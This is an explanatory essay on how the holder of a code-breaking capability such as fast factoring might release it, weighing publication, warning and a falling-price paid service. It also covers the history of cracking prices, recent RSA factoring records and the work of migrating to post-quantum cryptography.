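# Selling a dangerous capability at a falling price, or publishing it at once

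## What is the choice, and what have people proposed?

A dual-use capability is a method or tool that has both valuable and harmful uses. The person, company or state that has one must decide how to release it. The standard example is a person who finds a fast way to factor large numbers, that is, to find the prime numbers that multiply together to give a number hundreds of digits long. Much of the encryption in everyday use is safe only as long as nobody can do this. The finder, or *holder*, could read strangers' messages and forge their signatures, but she could also warn them. She might publish the method at once, announce that she has it and publish later, or keep it to herself and sell what it produces, at a price that starts beyond almost everyone's reach and falls until anybody can pay.

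Cryptographers, computer scientists and at least one novelist have argued over this choice since the early 1990s, mostly as a hypothetical question. By 2026 it had become a practical one. In March of that year Google published an estimate of the quantum computer needed to break a common form of encryption, but withheld the circuits for doing so. The security consultant Marin Ivezic recounts the episode in *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (2026).

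### Keys, factors and P = NP

Older ciphers use the same secret key to lock and unlock a message, so two people must share the key before they can write to each other. This is difficult if they have never met, and impractical for an online shop with ten million customers. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, gives each person a public key to share with everyone and a private key to keep secret. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message that only the private key can unlock. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. This lets a phone confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

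The two keys must be related to work together, but an outsider must not be able to work out the private key from the public one. RSA, the best-known system, relates them using primes, and a toy version needs only school arithmetic. Suppose the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11. Their product, 33, goes into the public key along with a second number, here 3. To send the message "4", the sender calculates 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver's private number is 7, so she multiplies seven 31s together and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. She found the 7 by subtracting 1 from each prime, multiplying the results (2 × 10 = 20), and looking for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the public 3 and divided by 20. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can do the same calculation and read everything.

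Anyone can split 33 into its prime factors, but a typical real key uses a number 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits. A computer can multiply two primes to make such a number almost instantly, but no published method can split it again. The economist William Stanley Jevons had noticed by the 1870s that multiplying is much easier than factoring. *An Early Idea on Factoring*, a set of lecture slides, quotes him challenging readers to find the two factors of 8,616,460,799, which he thought nobody but himself would ever know. They are 89,681 and 96,079, and a computer can find them by brute force after some 45,000 divisions. But every two digits added to the number multiply the work of brute force by ten, and the cleverer methods also become impractical long before 617 digits.

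Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin and many newer systems, rests on a problem related to factoring. The owner of a key starts from a publicly known point on a curve and, using a fixed rule for "adding" points, adds it to itself a secret number of times. The resulting point is her public key, and the secret number is her private key. Repeated doubling lets her compute the public key in a few hundred operations, even when the secret number has 77 digits. Mathematicians call the reverse task, finding the number from the point, the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a comparable shortcut for it. A fast factoring method would not automatically solve it, but Dark Reading's *Preparing for Possible Future Crypto Attacks* points out that progress on discrete logarithms can bring progress on factoring. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key encryption,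 saw "a worrisome fragility" in how much depends on these two problems. Audun Jøsang quotes him in *A hard problem* (1998), the closest thing to a scholarly treatment of what a discoverer should do.

Many of the proposals start from a much broader question than factoring, which is whether P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly *check* a proposed answer. Factoring is in NP because anyone can check two factors by multiplying them. If P = NP, then every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most specialists have long expected that P does not equal NP.

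The hardest problems in NP are called "NP-complete". In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Scott Aaronson gives scheduling flights, laying out microchips and finding short proofs of theorems as examples. He explains that NP-complete problems are all re-encodings of each other, so a fast algorithm for any one would give fast algorithms for the rest. A popular example is 3-SAT, where the task is to find settings that satisfy every condition on a long list, and each condition has the form "this is true, or that is false, or the other is true".

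Someone with a practical algorithm for 3-SAT could therefore factor large numbers and break elliptic curves too. A factoring algorithm would not necessarily solve 3-SAT, since nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete. The two discoveries present different choices, though people who write about the dilemma often conflate them. A 3-SAT algorithm would be enormously useful in medicine and industry, whereas a factoring algorithm would be useful mainly for breaking codes. (Jøsang expected fast factoring to have considerable effects elsewhere in science and industry, but he names none.) After a factoring breakthrough, users can respond by *migration*, replacing the broken encryption with something the method cannot break. The replacement is usually post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures built to resist quantum computers. A practical proof that P = NP would break those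 too. It would leave little besides keys exchanged over quantum links and the one-time pad, a string of random digits as long as the message, which both sides must already share and may use only once.

It is also possible that P = NP but the algorithm is too slow to use, with a running time that grows as, say, the hundredth power of the problem's size. Richard Lipton, in *Insider Baseball and P=NP* (2009), thought that even this would matter, since anyone responsible for security would worry that someone might later find a much faster algorithm. He wanted people to start planning replacements for current encryption before a proof appeared.

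### Methods, results and three plans

The holder can give away the *method*, which is the recipe, or a *result*, which is one answer produced with it, such as one broken key.

A recipe of this kind may be very short. In *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* (2026), George Hotz, a programmer known as geohot, guesses that 500 lines of Python would be enough. Such a recipe is easy to copy, and once a few thousand people have it, no court order could get it back. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept it classified until December 1997. It could choose when to release the work, but could not make it secret again afterwards.

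A capability sold as a service can be shut off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to shut off its two most capable models for every customer. Ivezic writes that the order took effect within hours of the letter arriving. This was possible because customers had only received answers from the models and had no copies of them. Stopping a code-breaking service would not undo its past sales, so the owners of keys it had already broken would still have to replace them.

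The idea of selling results while hiding the method dates back to at least October 1993, when a contributor to the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum on cryptography and privacy, posted a short note called *RSA Security* (1993). The writer reasoned that anyone who discovered fast factoring would be foolish to announce it, and would do better to go quietly to a government or a company and offer to break RSA keys "For X dollars each". The buyer could check every answer by multiplication, so the seller would never have to explain how they found it. This is the simplest form of the *paid service*, and it works because multiplying the factors is much easier than finding them, which is also what RSA relies on.

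Three plans for release follow from the distinction. Under *immediate publication*, the holder publishes the full method with no warning period. Under *delayed publication*, she announces that she has the method, sells nothing, and publishes it on a stated date. The third plan is a paid service with a *price schedule*, an announced timetable by which the price of a result falls until the method itself is free. If the first price were $100 million a key and it halved every month, a key would cost about $95 after twenty months. Early on, only a rich buyer with a very valuable *target* (a person or organisation that the capability can be used against) would find a key worth buying.

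Saying nothing at all is a fourth possibility, and for many people the first that comes to mind.

### Silence, warning and release

In 2011 someone posted a game called *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* on LessWrong, a forum concerned with rationality and AI. A fair number of the replies were jokes, such as one contributor's plan for a documentary about visiting every town hall in America by the shortest route. Others said they would settle famous conjectures, or use the algorithm to play the stock market and sell products that nobody else could make, then spend the proceeds on building a benevolent superintelligence.

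The discussion of release began with a commenter who thought the discoverer of a fast 3-SAT algorithm should be "really really quiet about it". The commenter was worried about AI rather than encryption. A fast 3-SAT solver can search for the most compact model that explains a set of observations, then search for the sequence of actions that would, according to that model, produce a chosen outcome. The commenter argued that the first search amounts to learning and the second to planning, so the algorithm would make a dangerous AI easy to build but would help much less with making one safe.

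Another member would have released it, arguing that if one person can find such an algorithm, others probably can too, which is the problem of *rediscovery*. The worst uses, such as reading encrypted traffic, work only while the victims are unaware that anyone can do it. Once they know, they fall back on one-time pads, which limits the damage. Meanwhile, many ordinary industries need to solve NP-complete problems every day. The advocate of silence partly agreed, replying that if the fear about AI was mistaken, then release was right, but with notice. The discoverer would anonymously demonstrate the ability to banks, security institutions and perhaps the public, and announce a release date one to two years away. This brief reply in a comment thread proposes delayed publication, but doesn't explain why the delay should be one to two years rather than five.

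Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reached a similar conclusion when a reader of his blog asked him the question. In *Should you reveal a P = NP algorithm?* (2014), he advises the discoverer to check that the algorithm works by using it to produce some bitcoins, "but not enough to notice". She should then warn the internet companies so that they can modify their systems, and publish. Fortnow thinks the benefits, such as curing diseases, greatly outweigh the harm. He expects that somebody else will find the algorithm if she keeps it secret, so she may as well take the credit. Publishing also prevents governments from hiding the method.

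Fortnow's model for the warning was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that had come to light that same month. The comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because Heartbleed was a programming mistake that could be fixed with a software update. If factoring is easy, RSA can't be fixed, and every organisation that relies on it has to replace it. Fortnow doesn't specify how long the companies should have.

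He says that telling Google about an algorithm will achieve nothing, but that Google will listen to someone who hands over Google's own private keys. A commenter called this naive and cited Serge Humpich, who found a flaw in the French bank-card system and tried to negotiate with the banks. They did not believe him, so he bought a metro ticket with a forged card to prove the flaw was real, and they prosecuted him.

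Fortnow returned to the subject when the television comedy *Silicon Valley* gave its characters the same problem. Their AI has found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, and launching their product would reveal it, so they decide to sabotage the launch in public to keep anyone from trying to copy their work. In *Silicon Valley Ethics* (2020), Fortnow sides with the character who protests that the technology could help scientists cure cancer: "I'd take broken encryption over cancer any day." He adds that people could still encrypt with quantum methods or with one-time pads distributed on USB drives. His argument is strong for P = NP, but it doesn't apply to a method that only breaks codes, since fast factoring wouldn't help cure disease. Specialists also disagree about how attractive a world where P = NP would be. Fortnow's book *The Golden Ticket* calls it the "Beautiful World", but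 Aaronson replied in *Two P vs. NP updates (neither of them technical)* that he would have called it hideous, because technical creativity would be mostly worthless there.

William Gasarch, who writes the same blog with Fortnow, took up the point five days later in *What would you do if you showed P=NP?* (2020). He agreed that the world would be better off in some ways, but he worried about the transition from public keys to privately shared ones. He asked how much damage it would do, and whether the world would recover enough to enjoy the benefits. He gave no estimate, but his question exposes a weakness in any argument that weighs only long-run gains against long-run losses. His example of how well private keys now work is a thumb drive with a billion random bits, which is enough for 125 megabytes of messages to one correspondent, or a few dozen photographs. A commenter asked how people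 would deliver such keys safely. Another pointed out that even a quick switch would not protect messages already sent under the old system, which an eavesdropper may have stored.

Jøsang worked through most of this in 1998, in a paper for a Nordic conference on computer security. He considers the options for someone who can break a public-key system as fast as its users can encrypt with it. Publishing without warning is the worst option he can imagine, because thousands of systems, including some in finance and defence, would become insecure at once. Keeping quiet is simple but "unbearable", because the discoverer would know that others were likely to find the method, or already had, and that she could have done something. He advises against selling because only governments and criminals would want to buy. He recommends giving a warning far enough ahead of publication for industry to adapt.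 But he acknowledges that from the day of the warning, everybody would know that one person could break everything, and they would have only her word that she wouldn't. If people didn't trust her, they might have to switch off thousands of services straight away, and the warning would then cause much of the damage it was meant to prevent.

Hotz would skip the warning and tells whoever ends up with a fast factoring algorithm to put it on GitHub, the code-sharing site. He thinks it is only a matter of time before AI finds one, because factoring has a structure that an AI could learn to see further into. He predicts that nobody could then immediately tell who owns which cryptocurrency, who may log in to which computer, or what software an iPhone has to run, and he welcomes all of this. He says public-key encryption lets companies lock people out of devices they have paid for and keeps class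 divisions in place, and he compares its collapse to the biblical Jubilee, the fiftieth year, in which debts lapse. Hotz and Jøsang therefore expect roughly the same immediate effects but disagree about whether they would be a catastrophe. Hotz does not discuss the people whose medical records and private letters the same encryption protects. But he does argue from what fast factoring itself would do, whereas Fortnow relies on cures that only the larger discovery could bring.

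### The sellers

Gasarch said that if he ever proved P = NP, he would first reread Matt Ginsberg's novel *Factor Man* (2018), which is about an anonymous computer scientist who has found a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Ginsberg, who says he worked on the question for most of his career without much success, told BookTrib (2018) that the book is fundamentally about how such a person could release the discovery without destroying the world or getting killed.

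The hero's plan has four stages. First, he sets up a website and factors numbers that the public sends him, starting at 64 bits and working upward. According to the fullest account among NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, he means to reach 255 bits after three years, and he hopes that governments and companies will use the time to find other ways of protecting their data. He then auctions an exclusive one-year licence to the algorithm, barring the Chinese from the auction. The US government receives the algorithm next, and finally everyone does, free of charge. An online review titled *Factor Man* instead gives the pace as one bit a day, which would finish the demonstrations in little more than six months. Taking three years would mean adding a bit about every six days.

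Gasarch, in his *Review of Factor Man*, called the hero's plan a pretty good way to cash in without creating economic havoc. It is, but most of the safety comes from the first three years, when he sells nothing and is in effect delaying publication while giving unusually vivid warnings. The auction that follows is riskier than the 1993 scheme of selling broken keys one by one, because the winner receives the method. For a year, that company can break any encryption its rivals haven't replaced, and the hero can't withdraw the method if he regrets the sale.

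The demonstrations also contain a technical slip. *Book Review Factor Man* (2018), on the blog Windows on Theory, objects that factoring 128-bit and 256-bit numbers would impress nobody, since researchers had already factored 768-bit numbers, and suggests that readers mentally replace "bits" with "bytes". That fixes the slip, because 256 bytes is 2,048 bits, the size of a typical RSA key. But a man who factors any 2,048-bit number mailed to him is giving away results he could sell, because the sender may have copied the number from a bank's public key.

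A warning or a price list is useless if people take the holder for a crank, and cranks are common. Every plan except immediate publication and silence therefore needs a way to convince people that the capability is real. Raymond Chen (2018), a Microsoft engineer, describes a correspondent whose program factored 64-bit numbers in a second and supposedly took only twice as long when the length of the number doubled. Chen calculated that a 2,048-bit key should then take 32 seconds on the man's own laptop, but the man's excuse was that he had no supercomputer.

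The cypherpunks also discussed how to prove such a capability. Adam Back's *proving that one knows how to break RSA* (1998) responds to a report that a former government laboratory employee had a secret factoring method, which an anonymous reply dismissed as garbage. Back wanted the claimant to factor both the challenge numbers that the company RSA had published years earlier and fresh ones, in case he had spent three years factoring an old one. Fresh numbers bring back the problem of the bank's key. To avoid this, a commenter on a cryptography forum, under CrimsonDark's answer to *If a cryptanalytic breakthrough is made, what process should be followed?*, recommends using only the published challenges, whose factors can't be used to read anyone's mail. Another commenter has a neater idea, in which the holder treats an unsolved challenge number as a public key, works out the matching private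 key, and uses it to sign a statement such as "I can break RSA". Anyone can verify the signature, which reveals neither the method nor the factors.

Back's message also shows how the early discussions imagined a sale. He calls the question an old favourite on the list and says the discoverer would want to prove the ability, get the highest price for the algorithm, and stay alive. He considers selling to a single highest bidder, or to several buyers who each sign a non-disclosure agreement, but doubts that such agreements could protect anything so valuable. That doubt is a good reason to sell the algorithm's results instead. A page on Colin and Rachel Wright's website, *Suppose We Have An Algorithm For An NPC Problem*, describes a harmless version in which an amateur with a promising algorithm offers to solve companies' scheduling and planning problems for money, partly to get the algorithm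 taken seriously.

### The falling price

Nobody in these discussions proposes lowering the price on a timetable. The 1993 note sets a fixed price, X, Back proposes an auction, and the LessWrong members and Fortnow sell no access to broken keys. Reviewers of *Factor Man* describe one sale followed by two gifts. Hardly anyone has written about a falling price schedule, which is a little surprising given how close several of these people came to the idea.

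The proposals most similar to a falling price schedule also use a high price to limit how a capability is used, but they intend the price to stay high. The cryptographer Mayank Varia, interviewed on The CyberWire's *Research Saturday* (2018), described encryption that anyone could break, but only at a very high cost per message. Police could afford to read a few important messages, while criminals would find it poor value. *Risk Tokens*, a LessWrong post, similarly proposes limiting dangerous uses of AI models by charging more for the requests that are most dangerous to the world. Under a falling price schedule, the seller assumes that the targets will have moved to safer encryption by the time attacking them is cheap.

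The plan combines parts of older ones. It uses the cypherpunk's offer of broken keys at X dollars each, but lets X fall. As in Ginsberg's plan, access widens on an announced calendar from one rich buyer to everyone. Ginsberg sells a licence, but here the holder sells results, so she keeps the method until the last day and can still halt the sales if they go badly. The public end date comes from the LessWrong proposal and from Jøsang. The new element is that the capability is in use before that date. A holder who follows Jøsang's advice asks the world to believe that nobody will be attacked before publication, while one who announces a price schedule promises that some people will be, starting with those whose secrets are worth the most.

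Nobody has said what the starting price should be or how fast it should fall. The published timetables are the LessWrong commenter's one to two years and Factor Man's five or so, and neither author had to work out how much to charge for a broken key in the meantime.

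## How does a falling price decide who is attacked first?

Suppose the holder opens at $100 million a key and halves the price every three months. An attacker has no reason to buy a broken key until it costs less than he can gain from it. The day that happens is the target's *exposure date*, and a short formula gives it. Call the opening price p0, the number of months it takes to halve h, and the key's value to whichever attacker wants it most v. Then:

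exposure date, in months = h × log2(p0 / v)

The log2 term counts how many halvings bring the opening price down to the key's value, v. A $50 million key takes one halving, so its exposure date is month 3. A $1 million key takes 6.6 halvings and is exposed around month 20, while a $1,000 key takes 16.6 and is exposed around month 50. With these numbers, a key worth a tenth as much is exposed ten months later. A target that migrates before its exposure date is safe, except that its old messages remain exposed.

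In this example, free release comes after five years, when the price has reached $95. The table gives exposure dates, in months, under this plan and two others.

| Value of the key to an attacker | Falling price | Immediate publication | Publication after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| $50 million | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| $1 million | 20 | 0 | 24 |
| $390,000 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
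| $1,000 | 50 | 0 | 24 |
| $95 or less | 60 | 0 | 24 |

Nobody does worse under the falling price than under immediate publication, though the owners of the most valuable keys do no better. Compared with a 24-month delay, the falling price gives targets worth less than about $390,000 (the price after eight halvings) up to three more years, and gives targets worth more than that less time. An arms maker's key is probably worth more than $390,000 and a dentist's less. There are many more dentists, but an attack on a big target can hurt small ones too, since a bank's key protects its customers' money. Exposing the most valuable targets first would make sense if they could also migrate fastest, but large organisations may need years.

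The holder can adjust both the opening price and the halving time h. Doubling the opening price gives everyone another three months, and opening at $100 billion instead of $100 million gives everyone another thirty. At that price she would have few customers for the first couple of years, so in effect she would be delaying the sale. Changing h lengthens or shortens the time between attacks on the richest targets and attacks on the poorest.

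### What selling adds to waiting

If she can keep the method secret for five years, she could also sell nothing for five years and then publish. Every target would then have until month 60 before it could be attacked with the method, which is at least as long as it would have under the falling price. Selling is therefore justified only if it has some benefit that waiting can't provide.

One candidate is proof, but the published challenge numbers already provide that harmlessly, as a contest did for an older cipher. DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977, had 56-bit keys, so there were about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Officials maintained that breaking a single message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, won a contest to decrypt a puzzle message set by RSA Laboratories, using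 a machine that had cost less than $250,000. EFF said the machine tried 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. The group then published the chip designs and software in a book, on paper only, because US export rules might have made it a crime to put them online.

Another is pressure to act, and a real paid service provides an example. MS-CHAPv2 is a Microsoft login method that many companies used for wireless networks and for VPNs, which are encrypted links into an office network. *Moxie Marlinspike announces cloud-based encryption cracking service* (l33tdawg, 2012) reports that in July 2012 Marlinspike, a security researcher, told the hacking conference Def Con that he could break MS-CHAPv2, and opened a website, CloudCracker, that would break it for $200. The attack took no more work than finding one DES key, however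 long the password was. Infosecurity Magazine's *PPTP traffic should be considered unencrypted* reported that a machine from his co-presenter David Hulton's company found the key in half a day on average and 23 hours at worst.

Microsoft issued a security advisory the following month. Its announcement, *Weaknesses in MS-CHAPv2 authentication* (2012), credits Marlinspike's presentation with the breakthrough, so the talk might have been enough without the sales. Rich Graves thought only the service was new. In a post to a university security list, which Shamblin (2012) quotes in *Wireless WPA2 MSCHAPv2*, he wrote that breaking DES had required an outlay of about $250,000 in 1998 and now cost $200 each time, with nothing up front. Either way, the pressure didn't fully succeed. CloudCracker later went offline, and crack.sh, whose hardware had been doing its DES work, opened a replacement because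 people kept asking for one.

CloudCracker advertised to penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. Its predecessor, WPA Cracker, was more useful to defenders. It tried 135 million likely passwords against a wireless network for $17, or $34 for a faster run, according to techpartner.news' *Ethical hacker starts WPA cloud cracking service*. If none worked, the company learned that its password was not among them. The attack on MS-CHAPv2 always worked, so a company that paid for it learned only what it could have read in Microsoft's advisory. Paying for fast factoring would be just as uninformative, since all RSA keys of a given length would be equally weak. A security officer might still want a demonstration to frighten her board, though she could justify paying $200 for it but not $50 million.

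That leaves revenue, which the holder certainly can't earn by waiting. *Make A Trillion Dollars* (2021), a post on Lipton's blog, points out that an algorithm for hard problems wouldn't have to work every time, because breaking even a fraction of messages could be worth an immense amount. A public-spirited holder might spend the money helping small organisations migrate. But she would also have a reason to want migration to go slowly, because every target that replaces its key is a lost sale. She might also take money from targets to leave their keys alone, which begins to look like extortion.

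### Worth it to whom?

The formula uses the key's value to an attacker, which can be very different from its owner's wealth. A dissident's email might be worth $1,000 to a thief but $5 million to the government that wants to jail her, which moves her exposure date from month 50 to month 13. So the falling price protects many small targets, because nobody rich wants to attack them, but it doesn't protect the ones in most danger.

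A high price keeps out people who lack money, whatever their intentions. *How to make a security geek feel very old* (jmason.ie, 2012) quotes Zachary Harris, who had been breaking the keys that companies use to sign email. He could factor a 384-bit key on his laptop in a day and a 512-bit key on rented computers for $75. He said a 768-bit key was beyond "a normal person like me", but the government of Iran could probably factor one. A price that keeps out Harris but not Iran does a poor job of screening for intent. Raising it further doesn't help much against the largest states, since the United States spends more than $100 million a day on intelligence.

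Some keys also protect many people. A certificate authority is an organisation whose signature tells web browsers that a site is genuine, and anyone with its private key can impersonate any site to everyone who trusts it. If a million people each have $50 to steal, the key that exposes them all is worth $50 million, and someone would buy it at month 3. If each person had a separate key, they would all be safe until free release. In September 2026 Matthew McPherrin broke two certificate authority keys that shipped with the Netscape browser in 1999. They were only 512 bits long, and TLDR (2026) reports that each took a desktop computer about 30 hours to break. The certificates had expired long before, so he harmed nobody, but in 1999 the keys would have been worth far more than an ordinary website's key.

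One sale can even break keys that the holder hasn't sold. In a 2012 talk, *Factoring 1024-bit RSA*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues announced that they had broken 16,717 keys with an hour and a half of computing that cost $5. They didn't need a fast factoring method because poorly designed devices had picked some of the same primes, and a prime that two numbers share is easy to find even when factoring either number alone is infeasible. Someone who buys the factors of one such key can check them against every public key on the internet and break any that share a prime, without paying for them.

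Buyers can also share a key. A broken key is a pair of numbers, so whoever buys it can resell it, along with anything he has decrypted. If 32 criminals each value a key at $1 million, none of them will buy it alone before month 20, but they can afford it at month 5 if they pool their money. The holder could forbid resale, but Back's doubt about non-disclosure agreements applies to that too.

### Waiting for a better price

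Everyone can read the timetable, so a sensible buyer will wait rather than pay $50 million for a key worth $50 million. The risk is that the target migrates before he buys. Suppose the chance of that is 3% a month. Waiting another month then carries a 3% chance of losing his profit but takes a fifth off the price, so early on it is well worth waiting. The two effects balance when the price has fallen to about 12% of the key's value, nine months after the exposure date in the formula. He would buy the $50 million key at month 12, for about $6 million. The nine months are the same whatever the key's value, unless free release comes first.

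Competition between buyers can make it risky to wait for a lower price. If the key opens an account that only one thief can empty, each thief will buy as soon as the price drops below what the key is worth to them, because another could get there first. But two intelligence agencies can read the same mail, so neither has to hurry because of the other. The dates in the table are best read as the earliest at which an attack makes sense.

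The seller's own incentives are a bigger problem for the small targets. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), the economist Ronald Coase imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at a high price, the owner would want to sell more to people who would pay a bit less, then to people who would pay less still. Buyers would expect this and refuse the high price, so the price would fall almost at once to the competitive level. The holder of a factoring method is in a similar position. Once she has served everyone who will pay $50 million, she earns nothing until she lowers the price, and each result costs her almost nothing to produce. She also loses potential sales by waiting, because more targets migrate every month. She therefore has a strong reason to cut the price ahead of schedule, and if she does, the dentist who was counting on 50 months may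 get only 20.

Nancy Stokey's *Intertemporal Price Discrimination* (1979) studies a seller who can commit to a schedule of prices. In the basic case, where buyers foresee the prices and are as patient as the seller, she earns most by never cutting the price. A holder who wanted only money would therefore prefer a fixed high price if she could commit to it, and would end up cutting the price early if she couldn't. She would not choose a price that falls steadily to zero in either case, so the public would have to trust her to give up money or find a way to hold her to the plan.

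Coase suggested that the landowner could lease the land or promise to buy it back at the original price. Neither works for a broken key, because the customer would still know the factors afterward. The holder could instead promise to refund earlier buyers if she ever cuts the price ahead of schedule, which would make an early cut expensive. But she would need an enforceable contract, and a court probably would not enforce this one.

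CloudCracker opened at $200 and eight weeks later cut its price to $20 for a week, according to Boing Boing's *Exhaust all of DES and crack any MS-CHAPv2-based VPN* (2012). Customers who bought in August therefore paid ten times as much as those who waited until September. The announcement warned that extra orders might lengthen the queue. A queue also rations a dangerous service, but it favours whoever orders first.

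### Prices that fell without a plan

The price of breaking DES fell without anyone setting a timetable. An attacker who wanted one key had to pay about $250,000 in 1998 and $200 in 2012, so the price halved roughly every 16 months. The cost per key fell more slowly, because the $250,000 bought a whole machine that could have gone on to find another key every four or five days. Most of that money went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, so a second machine built from the published plans would have cost much less.

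The price of breaking a 512-bit RSA key fell at much the same rate. In the mid-1990s, specialists thought it would cost a few million dollars, and Harris did it for $75 in 2012. The price had therefore halved about every 14 months. At that pace, a fall from $100 million to $1,000 would take about two decades, compared with four years in the worked example.

The time needed to factor a 512-bit key also fell. In *Factoring as a Service*, Valenta, Cohney and colleagues trace it from seven months for a large academic team in 1999 to two and a half months on a single machine in 2009, and then to 72 hours for Harris. Their own method took under four hours. Goodin (2015), in *Breaking 512-bit RSA with Amazon EC2 is a cinch*, called their price of $75 an all-time low, but Harris had paid the same amount three years earlier for a slower result. Despite its name, "Factoring as a Service" was a set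 of published instructions for factoring keys on rented Amazon computers, so no holder of the capability could have raised its price or stopped its sale.

Many owners of weak keys ignored these prices. In March 2015, sixteen years after the first 512-bit factorisation, Valenta and colleagues found that 8.9 million web servers, or 26% of those they scanned, still accepted 512-bit RSA. That spring other researchers published FREAK, an attack that made modern browsers use these old keys, and by September the share was under 8%. Among mail servers, which got less attention, it was still 31%. Valenta and colleagues also found an email-signing key of just 128 bits, which a computer factored in 132 milliseconds. A falling price seems to have moved people much less than a named attack on software they used every day. That supports the argument for pressure, but FREAK's discoverers applied it by publishing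 their research and didn't need to sell anyone's key.

An announced schedule does have one advantage over the market, because its dates are known. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) found that forecasts of the cost of cracking DES had been "dead-on" since the late 1970s. Forecasts for RSA have done worse. The team that factored a 768-bit number in December 2009 thought it reasonable to expect that academics would factor a 1,024-bit key well within the next decade, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *768-bit Number Factored* (2010). In February 2020, the public record was 829 bits. Setting that record took tens of thousands of machines and about 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years of work for one processor core, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

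The record then stood for more than six years and fell twice in sixteen days. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) records that Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. *New RSA number factored* rates a key of that length as equal to a 74-bit DES-style key, which would take about 260,000 times as many guesses as DES itself. Lu put the market price of the computing at about $400,000. In *RSA-896*, Stephen Weis (2026) of Anthropic announced that on 19 September he had factored an 896-bit number with the company's AI model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that he used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. At Lu's rates that would cost nearly $900,000.

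Neither man paid those prices, because both used chips that would otherwise have stood idle. An attacker inside a company with spare chips likewise pays much less than an outsider who has to rent them, so the same key is exposed to the insider sooner. Weis thinks many organisations with large fleets of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found ways in November to make attacks on those keys even cheaper, but that 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

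Throughout these years, an owner who worried about the falling price could use a longer key. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), on factoring a 512-bit number with GPUs, cites earlier runs of a popular factoring program in which a 100-digit number took about one core-hour and a 150-digit number took 11,664, so every ten digits multiplied the work by six or seven. A truly fast method would remove most of this protection. If the work grew only as the cube of the key's length, moving from 2,048 to 4,096 bits would make a key only eight times as hard to break. Even if the holder charged eight times as much to break the longer key, its owner would gain just nine months.

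## Who has time to prepare, and who does not?

A longer key gains little time against a fast method, so the owner of a threatened key has to change to a different kind of encryption. Some owners can do most of this in a few months, but others have equipment that will still be using the old encryption in the 2040s unless somebody pays to scrap it. The case for any release plan therefore depends on how long the change takes and whether the people who need the most time would get it.

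### What migration involves

An organisation first has to find out where it uses the old encryption. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA encryption warning flags elliptic curves as bitcoin hits a two-year low* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA's instructions start with an inventory of every place where the operators use cryptography. Compiling one can be hard. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) explains that a single program may contain several copies of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, each doing a different job. Updating the operating system's copy does not update the copies inside the program, and the customer may have to ask the manufacturer what those are for.

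The organisation then waits for its suppliers. In August 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. OpenSSL added both in April 2025. But many government and regulated systems are allowed to use only software that has passed official validation, and OpenSSL's module didn't get its certificate until November 2026, about 19 months after the release. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products still have to test and ship new versions. Of the 854 validated modules that Hurst counted in December, 23 covered at least one of the new algorithms, and only 14 covered ML-DSA.

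Once the software exists, the organisation can replace its keys, certificates and devices. An intermediate authority signs a website's certificate, and a "root" authority, whose certificate ships with the browser, signs the intermediate's. A site can change its own key in minutes, but when an authority changes a key, every site below it needs a new certificate. Chrome's developers warn that a post-quantum signature can be over 20 times the size of those in common use, and a secure connection often relies on more than five signatures. To save space, browser makers and certificate authorities are adopting Merkle tree certificates, in which the authority signs a large batch at once and each site sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. Some small devices lack the memory for the new signatures. Others have the key for checking software updates fixed permanently in a chip,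 so someone has to replace the whole device.

The last step in migrating is to disable the old method, which often depends on other people. If a browser still trusts an authority's broken key, an attacker can use that key to forge a certificate for a site that moved to better encryption months ago. A website owner who migrates before her exposure date is therefore not fully safe until her visitors' browsers reject the old signatures, which can take years.

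### How long it has taken before

The retirement of SHA-1 shows how slow a fairly simple change can be. SHA-1 turns a document of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, and certificate authorities used to sign that fingerprint instead of the whole certificate. An attacker who can make two certificates with the same fingerprint can ask an authority to sign the harmless one, then copy the signature onto the other. In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a way to find two documents with matching fingerprints in about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than brute force.

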